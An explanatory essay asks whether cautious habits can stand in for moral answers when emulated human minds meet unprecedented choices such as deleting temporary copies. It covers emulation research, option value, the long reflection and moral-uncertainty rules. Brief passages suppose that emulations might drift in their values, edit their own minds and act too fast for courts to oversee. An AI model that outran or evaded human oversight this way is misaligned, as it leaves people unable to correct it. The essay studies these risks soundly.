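# Can caution stand in for moral answers? Human restraint in unprecedented choices and in emulated minds

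## What does it mean to answer a moral question with caution?

Whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet built one for a human being, or even for a fly. The idea comes up in AI safety because some researchers hope to get a trustworthy artificial mind by copying a person along with their values. Critics reply that people have no settled moral views about many of the situations such a mind would meet. Optimists answer that people can manage without settled views because they have cautious habits for when they don't know what is right, such as waiting, asking, and avoiding what they can't undo. If the critics are right that people lack settled views, the case for emulation depends on these habits.

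### Copying a brain

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes the procedure in three steps: scan the brain of a particular human, translate the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a model, researchers must give each neuron and connection a rule for how it behaves, which requires recordings from living brains. Running the model means computing all those rules forward in time, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.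 One running copy of such a mind is called an emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the causes of those outputs inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for moral questions without precedent, because the diary doesn't cover them. Stanford's Digital Brain Project, launched in November 2026, is a simulation in this sense, since nothing in its plan would copy one person's neurons. The team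 intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

Complete wiring maps still exist only for very small animals. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution was about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

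Researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons in the human brain in 2024, using 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that they had to extrapolate the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and ran about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. The essay considers a human emulation likely within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

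The closest thing to a running emulation of an animal is a virtual fruit fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of it walking toward food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it works. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons, and activity spreads along the mapped connections. The program then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body in real flies, and translates it into instructions such as turning or grooming. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the loop starts again. The leg movements come from controllers that engineers trained to imitate walking flies.

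It is therefore unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained it to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the brain model acts as a switch for routines already present in the body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly is not a full copy. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks optimistic, since even the hopeful Asimov Press essay allows about five years for mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone.

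Eon's list of what the fly model omits is the part that bears on ethics. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal, all of which change how a living fly responds to the same taste or touch. A wiring map does not contain these things. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), published in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that such a map shows which cell touches which and how many times, but not how strong the signal is or how learning alters it. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure every neuron's threshold.

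Omissions like these could remove much of a person's temperament. Certain Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine receptors cause compulsive gambling in some patients whose speech and memory are unchanged. An emulation might likewise pass for the original person in conversation but be much less careful. Arguments for the safety of emulations depend on much better copies than anyone now knows how to make.

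### Why a copied person might be safer

Whoever builds an AI from scratch has to give it human values. In 2017, Eth asked how a programmer would explicitly specify fairness or happiness, and called the task Herculean. Developers now rely mostly on examples and feedback, so they don't have to write the values out, but they must still judge whether the training worked. Copying a person's mind seems to avoid the whole problem, because nobody has to specify the values or even know what they are.

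Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made an early version of this case. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon called emulations a "relatively known quantity" and said they have our values. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) People already know a good deal about how humans behave, so they could prepare safeguards before the technology arrived. They could also test a candidate emulation repeatedly from the same starting point. A developer four years ahead of its rivals, with emulations running a thousand times faster than people, would have four thousand years of thinking time to spend on safety.

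Salamon expected emulated researchers to go on to build AGI themselves, and faster, so she did not treat emulation as an endpoint. She thought emulation would "probably" improve the odds. She also acknowledged that human values have downsides, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

Others in her circle shared the hope. Salamon's 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, cites an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The poll shows what participants at one workshop believed, but it is very weak evidence that they were right.

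Eth argues that a copied human brain would bring safeguards such as compassion, which an AI built from scratch would have only if someone succeeded in putting them there. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have some idea how to screen a human mind for antisocial tendencies. Small copying errors may do little harm, he adds, because the brain withstands small disturbances. The gambling patients suggest, however, that speech withstands them better than self-restraint does.

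He also attaches conditions. The copy has human values only to the extent that the original did. Each time an emulation modifies itself, it risks value drift, a gradual change in what it cares about that its earlier self would not have approved of. If emulations become cheap labour, market competition will favour profitable minds, which may not be the ethical ones. And brain research might first produce an AI only loosely modelled on the brain, which has all its messiness but lacks its compassion.

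The company Eon still pursues this hope. Its stated aim, quoted in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." The Asimov Press essayist came to the subject for the same reason but is now less certain of it because AI is moving so fast.

### The gaps come with the copy

Compassion is of limited use when it is unclear who could be harmed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* extends the worry to moral theory, which also developed in a world without AI and might fail when applied to the strange minds that designers could make. An emulation's mind is human, but its circumstances are strange because someone can copy, pause, reset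 or erase it. *Mortal Machines* (2025) discusses what mortality could mean for such a process. A more accurate scan does not settle these questions, because it only reproduces the original person's confusion more exactly.

One moral question is whether an emulation may start a copy of itself for an hour's work and then delete it. The economist Robin Hanson expects this to be routine. In *The Age of Em*, his forecast of an economy that runs on emulations, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. Shulman has argued that competition could favour lineages (all the copies that descend from one person) whose members accept such an end.

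Suppose an emulated lawyer, Ines, starts a copy of herself at nine o'clock to read a contract. The copy remembers Ines's childhood and remembers deciding a moment ago to make a copy. At ten it hands over its notes, and Ines deletes it.

If this is killing, it looks terrible, because at ten o'clock Ines permanently ends someone who has plans and may have spent the past hour discovering that she wants to go on. But much of what makes killing so bad is absent. Nobody grieves, Ines's projects continue, her children still have their mother, and only one hour of one life is lost.

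Now suppose that Ines stops the copy but keeps a saved state, a stored snapshot from which she could restart it. This resembles sleep or general anaesthesia, which people accept with little moral concern because the sleeper wakes up. If Ines never restarts the snapshot, the copy has no more experiences than it would have had after deletion, and there is no moment at which the pause became a death. Perhaps it matters whether she intends to restart it, or whether she still could, but ordinary sleep doesn't raise these questions.

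From Ines's point of view, the loss is more like forgetting. Patients under some sedatives talk and respond during a procedure and remember nothing of it afterwards, and no one thinks that somebody has died. By that comparison, Ines loses only an hour of memories, except for whatever is in the notes. But the patient's experience continues after the procedure, with a gap in it. At half past nine there were two streams of experience, and the one that read the contract does not continue. If the hour were ten years, the comparison with forgetting would be hard to believe, though nobody could say exactly how long is too long for it to hold.

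Ines's consent does not obviously justify the arrangement. She agreed to it at nine and the copy remembers agreeing, but the copy changes its mind at ten to ten.

These comparisons all hold in the cases they came from. In ordinary life, a person's stream of experience, memories and projects mostly end together, at death, so people seldom had to work out which mattered. Copying separates them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, therefore warn against simply applying current human norms to digital minds in every case. Even an emulation of the wisest person alive would start from the same norms as everyone else.

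### Verdicts and habits

An object-level answer is a verdict on the moral question itself, such as "deleting the copy is wrong" or "deleting the copy is fine." Ines may have no such answer and still act sensibly or recklessly. A cautious disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way while the object-level answer is missing. The optimists' case relies on four such dispositions.

Someone who keeps options open prefers acts that leave more choices for later, even if she has to give something up now. She gains option value, the benefit of holding a choice open until she knows more. Ines would pay for storage and save the copy's state at ten.

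Avoiding irreversible acts is a narrower habit. An irreversible act is one whose effects nobody can later undo without unacceptable sacrifice. A person with this habit refuses such acts, or demands much stronger reasons for them, but doesn't necessarily try to create new choices. For Ines, the deletion is the obvious candidate, but starting the copy may also have been irreversible. From nine o'clock there is somebody who might have a claim to continue, and nothing Ines does later can change the fact that the copy existed.

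Deferring means letting someone else's judgment replace one's own because they know more or have the right to decide. Ines could defer to a court, an ethics board, or the copy. Seeking agreement means waiting until the people with a stake in the matter can accept the plan. The two are easy to confuse, but a person who seeks agreement still has a say in the decision, while deferring may lead her to do what she thinks is mistaken.

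Habits like these can stand in for moral answers only if people can use them to decide what to do. If Ines has to know what she owes to copies before she can choose whether to save the copy, consult it or never start it, then the habits depend on the answer they were meant to replace.

People also need to have the habits, because a scan can capture only what is in the brain. If people praise caution more than they practise it, their emulations will too.

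Finally, the habits have to persist after empowerment, a large gain in what a mind can do, whether through authority, speed, numbers or intelligence. People acquired whatever caution they have among others of roughly equal strength, who could object and had time to do so. But Ines could start a thousand copies in a morning, run them too fast for any court to keep up, and edit the ones that hesitate.

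## Why might cautious habits hold where moral intuitions fail?

Optimists about emulation can grant that Ines has no idea whether deleting her copy is wrong. They are interested in what a person like her does next. Psychologists, environmental economists and philosophers each supply a part of the argument, though no single work puts the parts together. Combined, it runs like this:

1. People can tell when a case is new.
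2. When they can tell, they become more careful.
3. Care keeps the good outcomes within reach.
4. People who reflect later, with more time and knowledge, choose better among those outcomes than people who must choose now.
5. So people without a settled view about a new case will still tend to handle it well, and faithful emulations of them will too.

Cautious habits can work even if everyone's moral intuitions are wrong. People only have to notice that their situation is unfamiliar and leave the decision to someone better placed to make it, possibly themselves a year later.

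### Noticing and slowing down

A person needs memory more than moral insight to recognise a new case. *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty*, a 2026 meta-analysis of brain studies, describes novelty as the degree to which someone has not met an event before or has no memory of it. Surprise depends instead on what the person expected. Ines planned the deletion at nine o'clock, so it doesn't surprise her at ten, but she knows, without any theory of personal identity, that she has never done such a thing before.

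The feeling of novelty wears off, though. By the hundredth deletion, the act will seem ordinary, even if nobody has found out whether it is wrong. Premise 1 is therefore most likely to hold for first encounters. After that, people would need something else to keep them careful, such as a written rule.

The second premise is less secure, because a new situation can also make people curious. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* reports that laboratory participants choosing among options with unknown payoffs looked for new chances of reward but also tended to avoid the unknown. It suggests that participants in an earlier experiment may have been less cautious because they knew they could not lose much money. If so, caution should grow with the stakes. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) hypothesize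 that people usually approach uncertainty but avoid it when overall uncertainty is highest, because their mental capacity is limited. An unprecedented moral choice seems to be among the most uncertain cases.

One result complicates the step from the first premise to the second. In a study of 122 people of different ages, *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* separated how new an option was from how uncertain its reward was. All age groups leaned towards the newer options, but only the older participants avoided the more uncertain ones. Novelty by itself may therefore attract people, while uncertainty about what will happen slows them down. Ines knows exactly what will happen when she deletes the copy but is uncertain whether it matters, and the study did not test that kind of uncertainty.

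### Why the habit might travel further

People formed their intuitions about killing in a world where everyone dies once and nobody has a backup. They have practiced caution in more varied situations. The same person might try a medicine at half the dose, rent in a town before buying a house there, and ask before throwing out a colleague's papers. These cases have little in common except that the person knows too little and could not easily undo the act. A habit that has worked on so many subjects has a better chance with an unfamiliar one than a norm learned from a single subject. That chance is still uncertain, because people usually find out whether everyday caution helped, while Ines may never find out whether hers did.

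People who disagree about ethics can also share the habit. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. He adds other conditions that would help a society steer well, including that a wide variety of futures remains possible. On a smaller scale, someone who regards deletion as murder and someone who regards it as routine maintenance could both agree to save the copy's state. Each may expect to win the argument later, and their agreement can last as long as storage is cheap.

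### What an open option is worth

Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, expressed the third premise mathematically. In the standard example, a planner can preserve or develop a tract of wild land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know how much the wild land will be worth, but will by the start of the second period.

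Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares two planners who both leave the land alone in the first period. One waits for the information and then picks the better use. The other fixes the second-period use at the outset, by comparing averages. Let P be the second-period benefit if the land is preserved and D the benefit if it is developed, and let E[ ] stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. The first planner does better by

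option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term takes the benefit of the better use in each possible case and then averages across cases, while the second averages each use's benefits first and then takes the higher average. The difference can never be negative, because a planner who learns more can always ignore the new information and do what looked best at the start. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

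OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. If it does, keeping the forest for both periods is worth 320, and clearing it in the second period is worth 140. If the information turns out to be worth little, keeping the forest is worth 60, and clearing it later is still worth 140. When the two cases are equally likely, a planner who waits to find out before choosing gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, an average of 230. Committing at the outset to preservation gives an average of 190, and committing to clearing later gives 140. The option to wait is therefore worth 40, the difference between 230 and 190.

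Under this calculation, even a planner who cares only about the average outcome, and not about risk, has a reason to wait. This helps the optimists, because they don't have to show that disliking risk is itself wise.

The calculation assumes that the planner will learn something and will still be free to act on it. Fisher says that the power to postpone and the information gained by waiting are valuable only together. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The gain may also be small. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

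Irreversibility is also less clear-cut than in the two-period model. A cleared forest may grow back with a different ecology. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an act's effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them.

### A long period of reflection

The planner in the forest example is waiting for facts, but some philosophers have applied the same reasoning to values. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that if people are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims, preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value. This was part of his case for giving priority to preventing existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

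MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed setting aside a period for this learning, which they call the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of their statements about it. In MacAskill's version, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero. It then spends a very long time working out what is valuable while committing to as little as possible. It makes permanent choices, such as how to settle other star systems, only after that. He has suggested ten thousand years in one interview and perhaps a million in another, reasoning that either is short compared with the time humanity may have left.

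Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a choice that might come sooner. A country or company that seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

Ord asks for less in *The Precipice* (2020). He guesses that the reflection would take centuries and compares the period to the Renaissance, when ordinary life went on alongside the great intellectual projects. People could act before the reflection was finished, as long as they were confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each step that could be irreversible. This standard seems more usable, and it could apply to a single person. Ines would not need a complete theory of copies before erasing one, but she would need a better theory than she has at ten o'clock.

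Ord also recognizes that keeping options open can require restricting some of them. If humanity chose to end its own existence, for example, it would lose all its other options. He suggests delaying such choices or requiring a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do, in case people later come to think that one of them is right.

The case for the fourth premise rests largely on past moral errors. MacAskill cites Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. People today probably make mistakes just as bad, and a long period of argument might expose them. Argument did expose Aristotle's mistake, but abolition came more than two thousand years later, so the example is a better reason for patience than for confidence in any particular deadline.

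It also matters who does the reflecting. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and do it, because that would close options. He would have them supply arguments and leave the judgment to people, at least at first. The interviewer Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection might just look like politics. Ord agreed that current political debate falls well short, and said people would have to try very hard to reach a consensus that could last a thousand years. Some people might also act alone rather than wait. A reader asked how to prevent this without a totalitarian world government, and MichaelA replied that probably nobody had a detailed answer.

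### When waiting pays

Suppose Ines's law firm has kept saved states of all her old copies. It could erase them for good and spend the storage money on something useful. On view A, a stored copy has no claim to be restarted, and erasing the copies is worth +100. On view B, it does have such a claim, and erasing the copies is worth −100. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Ines gives view A a 60% chance of being right, so erasing them now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average.

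The firm could instead spend 10 on further storage while an ethics board studies the question, and then do what the board says. Let q be the probability that the board's verdict is correct, whichever view is true. If A is true, the firm gains 100 when the board is right. If B is true, it loses 100 when the board is wrong. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × q × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 100 − 10 = 100q − 50

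If the board is always right, waiting is worth 50, compared with 20 for erasing the states now. If the board is right 70% of the time, the two options are worth the same, and below 70% the firm would do better to erase the states now.

The threshold is 70% because Ines's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and a mistake in either direction costs 100. The board has to be right ten percentage points more often to make up for the 10 spent on waiting. If waiting cost 40, even an infallible board would leave the firm no better off than acting on her guess.

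This is consistent with Fisher's result that option value is never negative, because Fisher leaves out losses from waiting and assumes that people are free to ignore what they hear. If the board were no better than a coin toss, Ines could disregard it, erase the states and end up with 10, while a firm that always obeyed the board would end up with 0. Of the four cautious dispositions, deference is the most vulnerable to a bad judge.

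Waiting helps only if the later judge is good enough, and in ethics it is hard to tell who is. Nobody can check the ethics board's past verdicts on saved states against the right answers, as a planner can check a survey of the forest against what botanists later find there. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the truth, if there is one. Such agreement would be some evidence, but people can also agree because they share a mistake, as many did about slavery.

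Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a related objection to the claim that preventing human extinction is a safe bet even for people who mainly want to reduce suffering, because later generations can always decide not to spread into space. Gloor replies that if wise and compassionate people willing to change their minds are in charge by then, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. He worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. He still gives this option value some weight, but much less than its enthusiasts do. Gloor seems right, because keeping an option open does not improve the people who will later decide whether to use it.

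An emulation that puts off a moral question may leave it to a later version of itself. Ines, for example, can save every copy she stops and postpone the question for a year. By then, running fast and editing her own mind may have made her impatient with copies that want to live, and she will be the one who decides whether to keep the saved states.

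## Can caution decide anything without a moral view behind it?

The computer engineer Wei Dai once asked what people should do about a game that has accidentally evolved a species. The game runs on a very powerful computer, and the creatures in it seem to be sentient. Slightly condensed, Dai's questions to the player are these:

1. May she shut the game down?
2. May she do it if she saves the game's state first?
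3. What if she saves it but has no plan to resume it?
4. What if she can't save it but could recreate the creatures from the game's random seed? Does it matter whether she means to?
5. What if every run produces the same creatures, and many other copies are running across the galaxy, some of them forever?
6. What if two copies with identical creatures are running on her own computer and she wants to stop one?
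7. Does she have to prevent the creatures' suffering, or give them happier lives than they would have had without her?

Dai meant the questions to show that gut instincts can't be trusted in unfamiliar situations, but they also test the optimists' alternative. The player doesn't know what she owes the creatures and hopes the four cautious dispositions will be enough.

### Caution applied to the game

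Shutting the game down without saving it and leaving it running both have irreversible effects. Shutting it down would destroy the creatures for good, so a player who avoids irreversible acts or likes to keep her options open won't do it. The creatures would presumably object if they had a say, so deference and agreement also count against it. But while the game runs, creatures get hurt and die, and she can't undo that either. If their lives are mostly miserable, she allows thousands of irreversible harms in order to avoid a single irreversible act.

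Caution works best when the player can save the game and resume it tomorrow. The creatures won't notice the gap. Whether their lives are good or terrible, nothing gets worse for them during the pause, and she gains time to ask somebody. But she paused them without their agreement. To get it beforehand, she would have had to tell them that they live in a game, which they could never unlearn. A player who takes agreement seriously may therefore have to do something irreversible to get it.

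If she saves the game and never resumes it, the file on the disk is the same as if she intended to resume it. An option stays open whether or not anyone means to use it, so she can keep all her options open and never restart the creatures. She can put off the decision every day until the disk fails, without ever doing anything irreversible. This is harmless if the creatures only have a claim not to be destroyed, but not if they have a claim to live.

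The random seed is the number from which the program generates all its apparently random events, so the same seed produces the same history. That makes the shutdown reversible only if the replayed creatures are the ones she stopped, rather than new ones exactly like them. A replay would also put them through every famine in their past again.

Identical copies raise a similar problem. If she stops one of two copies, the species and every individual's memories survive in the other. Two equally cautious people could disagree about whether this is a massacre or a harmless deletion, because one thinks two identical lives matter twice as much as one and the other thinks a duplicate adds nothing.

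The last question is about helping, but the four habits mostly keep people from acting. If the player sends rain, she permanently changes the creatures' history, but some of them will starve if she doesn't.

Dai anticipated that a player might refuse every shutdown to be safe. But if shutting down is fine, she may be wasting a lot of resources that could create more value in some other way. The same computer might run a happier species, and she can't recover the energy it has already used.

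The habits can also conflict. Suppose the player defers to an ethics board, and the board tells her to delete the game without saving it. She must either overrule the board or do something irreversible. A sensible person would ask how bad the deletion would be if the board were wrong, but that is the moral question she hoped to postpone.

### Which losses count

The same difficulty arises in environmental law. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how people describe it. If the player ends a game, she can't undo "ending this run", but she can undo "ending the game" by starting another.

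People who worry about irreversibility usually mean a lasting change that is both serious and for the worse. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions. He also describes a concern about losing things, such as species, that are valuable in a way no substitute can match. Both ideas require a moral judgment. Deciding how much to give up to keep an option open requires knowing roughly how bad the loss would be. Calling something irreplaceable in the sense that matters requires knowing what was valuable about it, because even a smashed refrigerator is gone forever.

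In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tries to identify the losses that matter without first settling whether software can be conscious. He opposes all irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations or ideas, "except possibly by their owner." He considers the destruction worse when what is lost is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. He concludes from this rule that murder, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria are all wrong.

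Under this rule, how wrong it is to delete an emulation depends on whether other copies exist. Deleting one of several copies is at worst like property damage, because someone can restore it, but deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Aaronson speculates that quantum physics may prevent anyone from copying a biological brain in the relevant detail. If so, killing a human always destroys the only copy.

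A reader of Dai's post applied the rule to the game and concluded that the player may not shut it down outright, but may save it and stop as long as there is some chance it will resume. The reader also concluded that identical copies are expendable when the player needs the resources. The reader found the random seed unclear, and said the question about the creatures' welfare would need an additional moral framework.

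Dai replied with a universe of two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing by pressing. In a second version, the creature with the button can read the other's mind, and the other is suffering terribly, with no sign that it will stop. The first creature should then not press the button, because the other is a unique source of information. The suffering itself is not part of the reason.

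The first version counts against Aaronson's explanation more than against his rule. Blowing up the computer still destroys irreplaceable knowledge, even if there is no wider society to miss it. The second version is more damaging, because the rule leaves out something nearly everyone would consider. The reader answered that the rule was meant to make sense in many real situations, not in every imaginable one. That defence is fair for ordinary life, but emulations would be useful mostly in situations nobody has faced yet.

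Even within its limits, the rule requires moral judgments. People have to decide which knowledge is more valuable and who the owner is. Ines may perhaps erase her copy's memories if she owns them, but not if the copy does.

Dai's own tentative answer was that the player may shut the game down only if the creatures face more bad experiences than good ones and their value to others as a source of knowledge doesn't make up for it. If their future would be good on the whole, saving the game and never resuming it might be wrong. Dai was very unsure of this answer, but a player who accepted it would have to find out what the creatures' lives are like, which she can't do just by being careful with the off switch.

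### Whom to ask, and who decides later

Deference requires little moral theory when the question is technical. The player can ask an engineer whether the saved file is intact. But she can't find out whether the creatures should have a say by giving them one, because that assumes they should. Consulting only other humans assumes, at least for now, that they shouldn't. Seeking agreement raises the same problem, because the result depends on who gets a vote. If there are a billion creatures and each has a vote, their view will prevail, but if none of them does, she may need nobody's agreement but her own.

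She also has to think about who will control the saved game later. Lukas Gloor's worry about bad future decision-makers applies here, because anyone who holds the file has complete power over the creatures in it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the file ends up with someone who restarts the creatures in decent conditions, and a 10% chance that it ends up with someone who restarts them to torment them. Otherwise it stays on the disk. If the torment would be more than three times as bad as the decent lives would be good, deleting the file is better than saving it. Fisher's planner makes the later choice himself, but if the player saves the file, strangers will decide what happens to the creatures. Whether she should save the file depends partly on how she weighs torment against happiness, and people disagree about that.

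### The price of waiting

Dai's point about wasted resources also applies on a much larger scale. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible lives would be lost if humanity delayed settling space. If the energy of the stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could power simulated human minds, we would lose about 10²⁹ possible lives with each second of delay. Even if only biological humans count, the loss would be over ten trillion lives per second.

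Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The answer is very different on a person-affecting view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway and doesn't treat the absence of possible people as a loss. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best, on such a view, for people now alive if they could develop an AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest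 model, people have 40 years left on average without the AI and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, because better medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

Suppose that waiting would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. On the figures above, average life expectancy at launch would rise from 1,260 years to 1,274, or about 1.1%. But if people have 40 years left on average and die at a steady rate, about 2.5% die in each year of waiting. The added safety is therefore worth a delay of roughly five to six months, compared with ten million years on the other moral view. A careful person could hold either view, so she could not choose between these delays by caution alone.

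Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he suggested the view might be part of a more complex one, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" where several ethical outlooks share the decision.

The precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties include in some form, is roughly that people should avoid steps that create a risk of harm until they know those steps are safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues more generally that this principle, taken strictly, forbids every course of action, because regulation and inaction both create risks. For example, countries that burn less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear plants, which could cause irreversible harm of their own.

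People still feel that the principle guides them. Sunstein thinks this is because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they guard against changes for the worse and neglect the benefits they give up. They also tend to believe that nature is harmless, and they focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily.

The player could make the same mistake. The creatures have the same amount at stake whether the game runs until she stops it or the computer will erase it at midnight unless she pays for another day. But stopping feels like the risky act in the first case, while in the second she may see paying as an optional kindness.

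### Doubts about the rules

A player who can't tell which habit should give way might look for a rule for choosing between them. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed several, such as following whichever moral theory seems most probable, or choosing the act with the highest expected moral value, as in the calculation about Ines's stored copies. Andrew Sepielli's *Should You Look Before You Leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions a simpler one from Alex Guerrero, "Don't Know, Don't Kill". That rule would help a hunter who can't tell whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a person, but it may not help the player, who doesn't know whether stopping a saved game is killing at all.

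If she doubted the rule she picked, she would need another rule for choosing among rules, and so on without end. Sepielli observes that in practice people do stop, because they only need a rule for doubts they are conscious of. For example, he wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking about it.

This explains how people manage to act, but it doesn't make them safe. Sepielli imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is acceptable for a child. After a gulp of coffee or a rousing song on the hospital radio, she feels confident and writes the prescription. The parents would have no more reason to be comforted than if she had prescribed it while still in doubt. An emulation that has simply stopped feeling uneasy about deleting copies is in the same position as the doctor.

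Sepielli still thinks reflecting on rules is worthwhile. Someone who has compared several rules, and gives some weight to each one she finds plausible, is less reckless than someone who acts on the first that occurred to her. Doubt also has limits, since the doctor knows she shouldn't give the child turpentine, however unsure she is about the medicine.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney turns the regress into a formal argument. Suppose that a norm applies to a person only if she accepts it, and that she can't act on a norm she doubts without a higher norm that takes account of the doubt. Suppose also that a reasonable person is at least slightly unsure about norms at every level. Then, whatever she considers doing, she will find a norm at each level that forbids it and might be right. She would have to keep looking to higher norms for permission, so even a perfectly rational thinker could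 never permissibly do anything.

Tarsney rejects that conclusion and argues that at least one norm must apply to people whether they accept it or not. He considers a mathematical solution by Philip Trammell, who proved that under certain conditions the higher rules eventually agree on what is permissible. But the conditions are strict, and the rule of following the most probable theory violates one of them. The norm Tarsney exempts from doubt is to do whatever has the highest expected value given one's moral beliefs. This stops the regress, but to use it the player needs moral beliefs, including some probability that the creatures matter and some idea of how much.

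Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. A cook who adds a powder that might be harmful does wrong even if it turns out to be sweetener. But on Weatherson's view, a diner who suspects that eating meat is seriously wrong and eats it anyway does wrong only if eating meat really is wrong. He thinks that trying to avoid moral risk as such would require an unpleasant motive, a "moral fetishism" about doing the right thing. According to a review of his later book, *Normative Externalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denies that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated very similarly.

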